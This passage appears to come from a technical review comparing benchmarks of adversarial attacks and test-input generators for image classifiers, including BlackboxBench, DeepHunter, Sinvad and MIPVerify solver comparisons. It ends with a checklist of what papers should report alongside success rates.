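Unlike *AttackBench*, *BlackboxBench* covers attacks that can't read the target's gradients. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that only transfer images from surrogate models. They ran every attack with L2 and L∞ budgets, aiming both for any wrong class and for a chosen one. The query-based attacks used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. To check that 1,000 images were enough, Zheng and colleagues repeated some of the ImageNet tests on five random samples and found stable results.

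| What the attack can use | Best method |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | CISA |
| Hard labels, random search only | RayS |
| Scores | MCG |
| Scores, random search only | Square Attack |
| Surrogates only, any wrong class | SIA |
| Surrogates only, chosen wrong class | Bayesian Attack |

CISA and MCG also use surrogate models, so their lead over RayS and Square Attack comes partly from extra information. The random-search rows are more relevant to a tester who has no similar model to use as a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks with both distance measures, even attacks designed for only one, so an attack can rank low because it was run with a measure it wasn't designed for.

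A later benchmark, *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025), tested attacks that use several surrogates and refine their images by querying the target. Across 17 settings, these attacks did little or no better than attacks without the refinement, contrary to earlier papers' claims. The two benchmarks tested different methods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but CISA's and MCG's advantage may not carry over to a target that differs greatly from the surrogates.

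*BlackboxBench* covers attacks from 2017 to 2023, so it doesn't include the hard-label methods of 2025 and 2026. It has no symbolic tools, and it relies on the distance budget to preserve labels.

### Four image test generators under one protocol

The benchmarks above come from research on attacks. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four tools from the testing side:

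- DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer.
- DeepFault, which identifies neurons that are active when the classifier makes mistakes and changes the image to activate them further.
- AdvGAN, which trains a generator to produce a misleading change in a single step.
- Sinvad, the latent-vector search.

The classifiers were LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each dataset, each tool received ten separate groups of 100 seeds, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of seeds for which at least one generated image flipped the label, and the share of all generated images that did so.

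| Tool | MNIST, seeds | MNIST, images | CIFAR-10, seeds | CIFAR-10, images | ImageNet, seeds | ImageNet, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 72.0% | 6.0% | 34.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Sinvad | 89.0% | 89.0% | 52.3% | 80.2% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a label-flipping image for 72% of the seeds, but only one in 17 of the images it generated flipped the label. How well it performs therefore depends on which rate is used. For a tester who can automatically discard images that don't flip the label, the per-seed rate is the relevant one, and the per-image rate mainly indicates wasted computing time.

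Sinvad's 100% success rate on ImageNet is the highest in the table but the least useful. Its autoencoder couldn't handle images of that size, and the tool produced invalid images, some of them entirely black. A classifier still assigns a label to a black image, and because that label will rarely match the seed's, the image usually counts as a success.

The tools also had very unequal resources. Mzoughi and colleagues fixed the seeds and kept the default settings, but set no common limit on time, queries or distance. On ImageNet, AdvGAN took 60 seconds per image, DeepFault 743 and DeepHunter 1,080. If these are times per seed, each flipped seed took about 3 minutes with AdvGAN, 29 with DeepFault and 53 with DeepHunter, although AdvGAN and DeepHunter succeeded about equally often. DeepFault's jump from 1% on MNIST to 90% on CIFAR-10 may also be due more to default settings than to the method.

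Mzoughi and colleagues measured LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features, instead of asking people about the images. Sinvad's ImageNet images had the worst value, 0.94, so LPIPS can reveal an extreme failure, but it doesn't show whether a slightly redrawn 4 has become a 9. GIFTbench had people check the labels, but it kept the search algorithm fixed and varied the generative model. Neither comparison includes a symbolic tool.

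### Solvers and searches on the same classifiers

Very few studies run a solver and another kind of method on the same classifiers with the same budget, partly because of network size. Sun and colleagues noted in 2018 that symbolic encoding suits small and medium-sized networks, while gradient search also works on large ones.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) give the most thorough comparison of distances in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They took about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine small classifiers per dataset, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 weights each. For every image, they recorded the closest input that changed the classifier's prediction, as found by any of seven simple methods, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and plain random noise. They then used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, to find the closest such input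 that exists.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess distance of the seven methods | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images where the excess was below 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Average excess with faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |

A 4% excess has little effect on most success rates. If an image's nearest flip is at 0.050, the seven methods find one at about 0.052, so the solver succeeds and they fail only if the budget lies between the two. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, while the faster settings of the seven methods needed about eight hours on one desktop computer.

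These figures probably make the attacks look somewhat better than they are. Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which MIPVerify didn't finish with an exact answer, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worst on those images. The classifiers were also weak. Even with normal training, the CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly labeled only 48% to 56% of the unchanged images.

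A single attack can do much worse than a group of seven attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared an iterative gradient attack with the solver Reluplex on MNIST. The attack was usually close to optimal, but for the digit 9 on an adversarially trained network, the nearest inputs that changed the label were 21% to 47% closer under L∞ than those the attack found. Starting the attack from random nearby points didn't help much, but taking a small initial step towards the solver's answer did, so the attack could reach the nearest such input but had started in the wrong place.

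The other direct comparisons are partial. VNN-COMP 2026 included a plain gradient search alongside the verifiers, and Hong and colleagues compared PyCT only with differential evolution. No study seems to give a solver, a gradient attack and a search-based test generator the same seeds and budget and then have people check the labels. Comparisons are even more limited for text, because papers that share a target and a dataset often still use different query budgets, and few have readers check every generator's output.

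### What to report with a success rate

A reader can reproduce a success rate, or compare it with another, only if the paper states the following:

- The dataset, the number of seeds, how the researchers chose them, and whether they kept seeds that the classifier already got wrong.
- The exact classifier, including its training and its accuracy on the unchanged seeds.
- What counts as a success (any change of label, a change away from the correct class, or a particular wrong class), and whether the rate is per seed or per generated input.
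- The distance measure and budget, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the flip survives saving the image in an ordinary format. For text, this includes the permitted replacements and the share of words that may change.
- What the tool can see of the target, and any surrogate models it uses.
- The limit on queries, with gradient calculations counted separately, as well as the running time, the hardware and the number of restarts. Averages should state how they treat failures.
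- The version of the code, all settings, and the data on which the developers chose those settings.
- For a valid success rate, the number of people who judged each input, the question they answered, the rule for disagreements, and how often they gave unchanged inputs their official label.
- The result for every seed, including failures, since paired comparisons are impossible without it.
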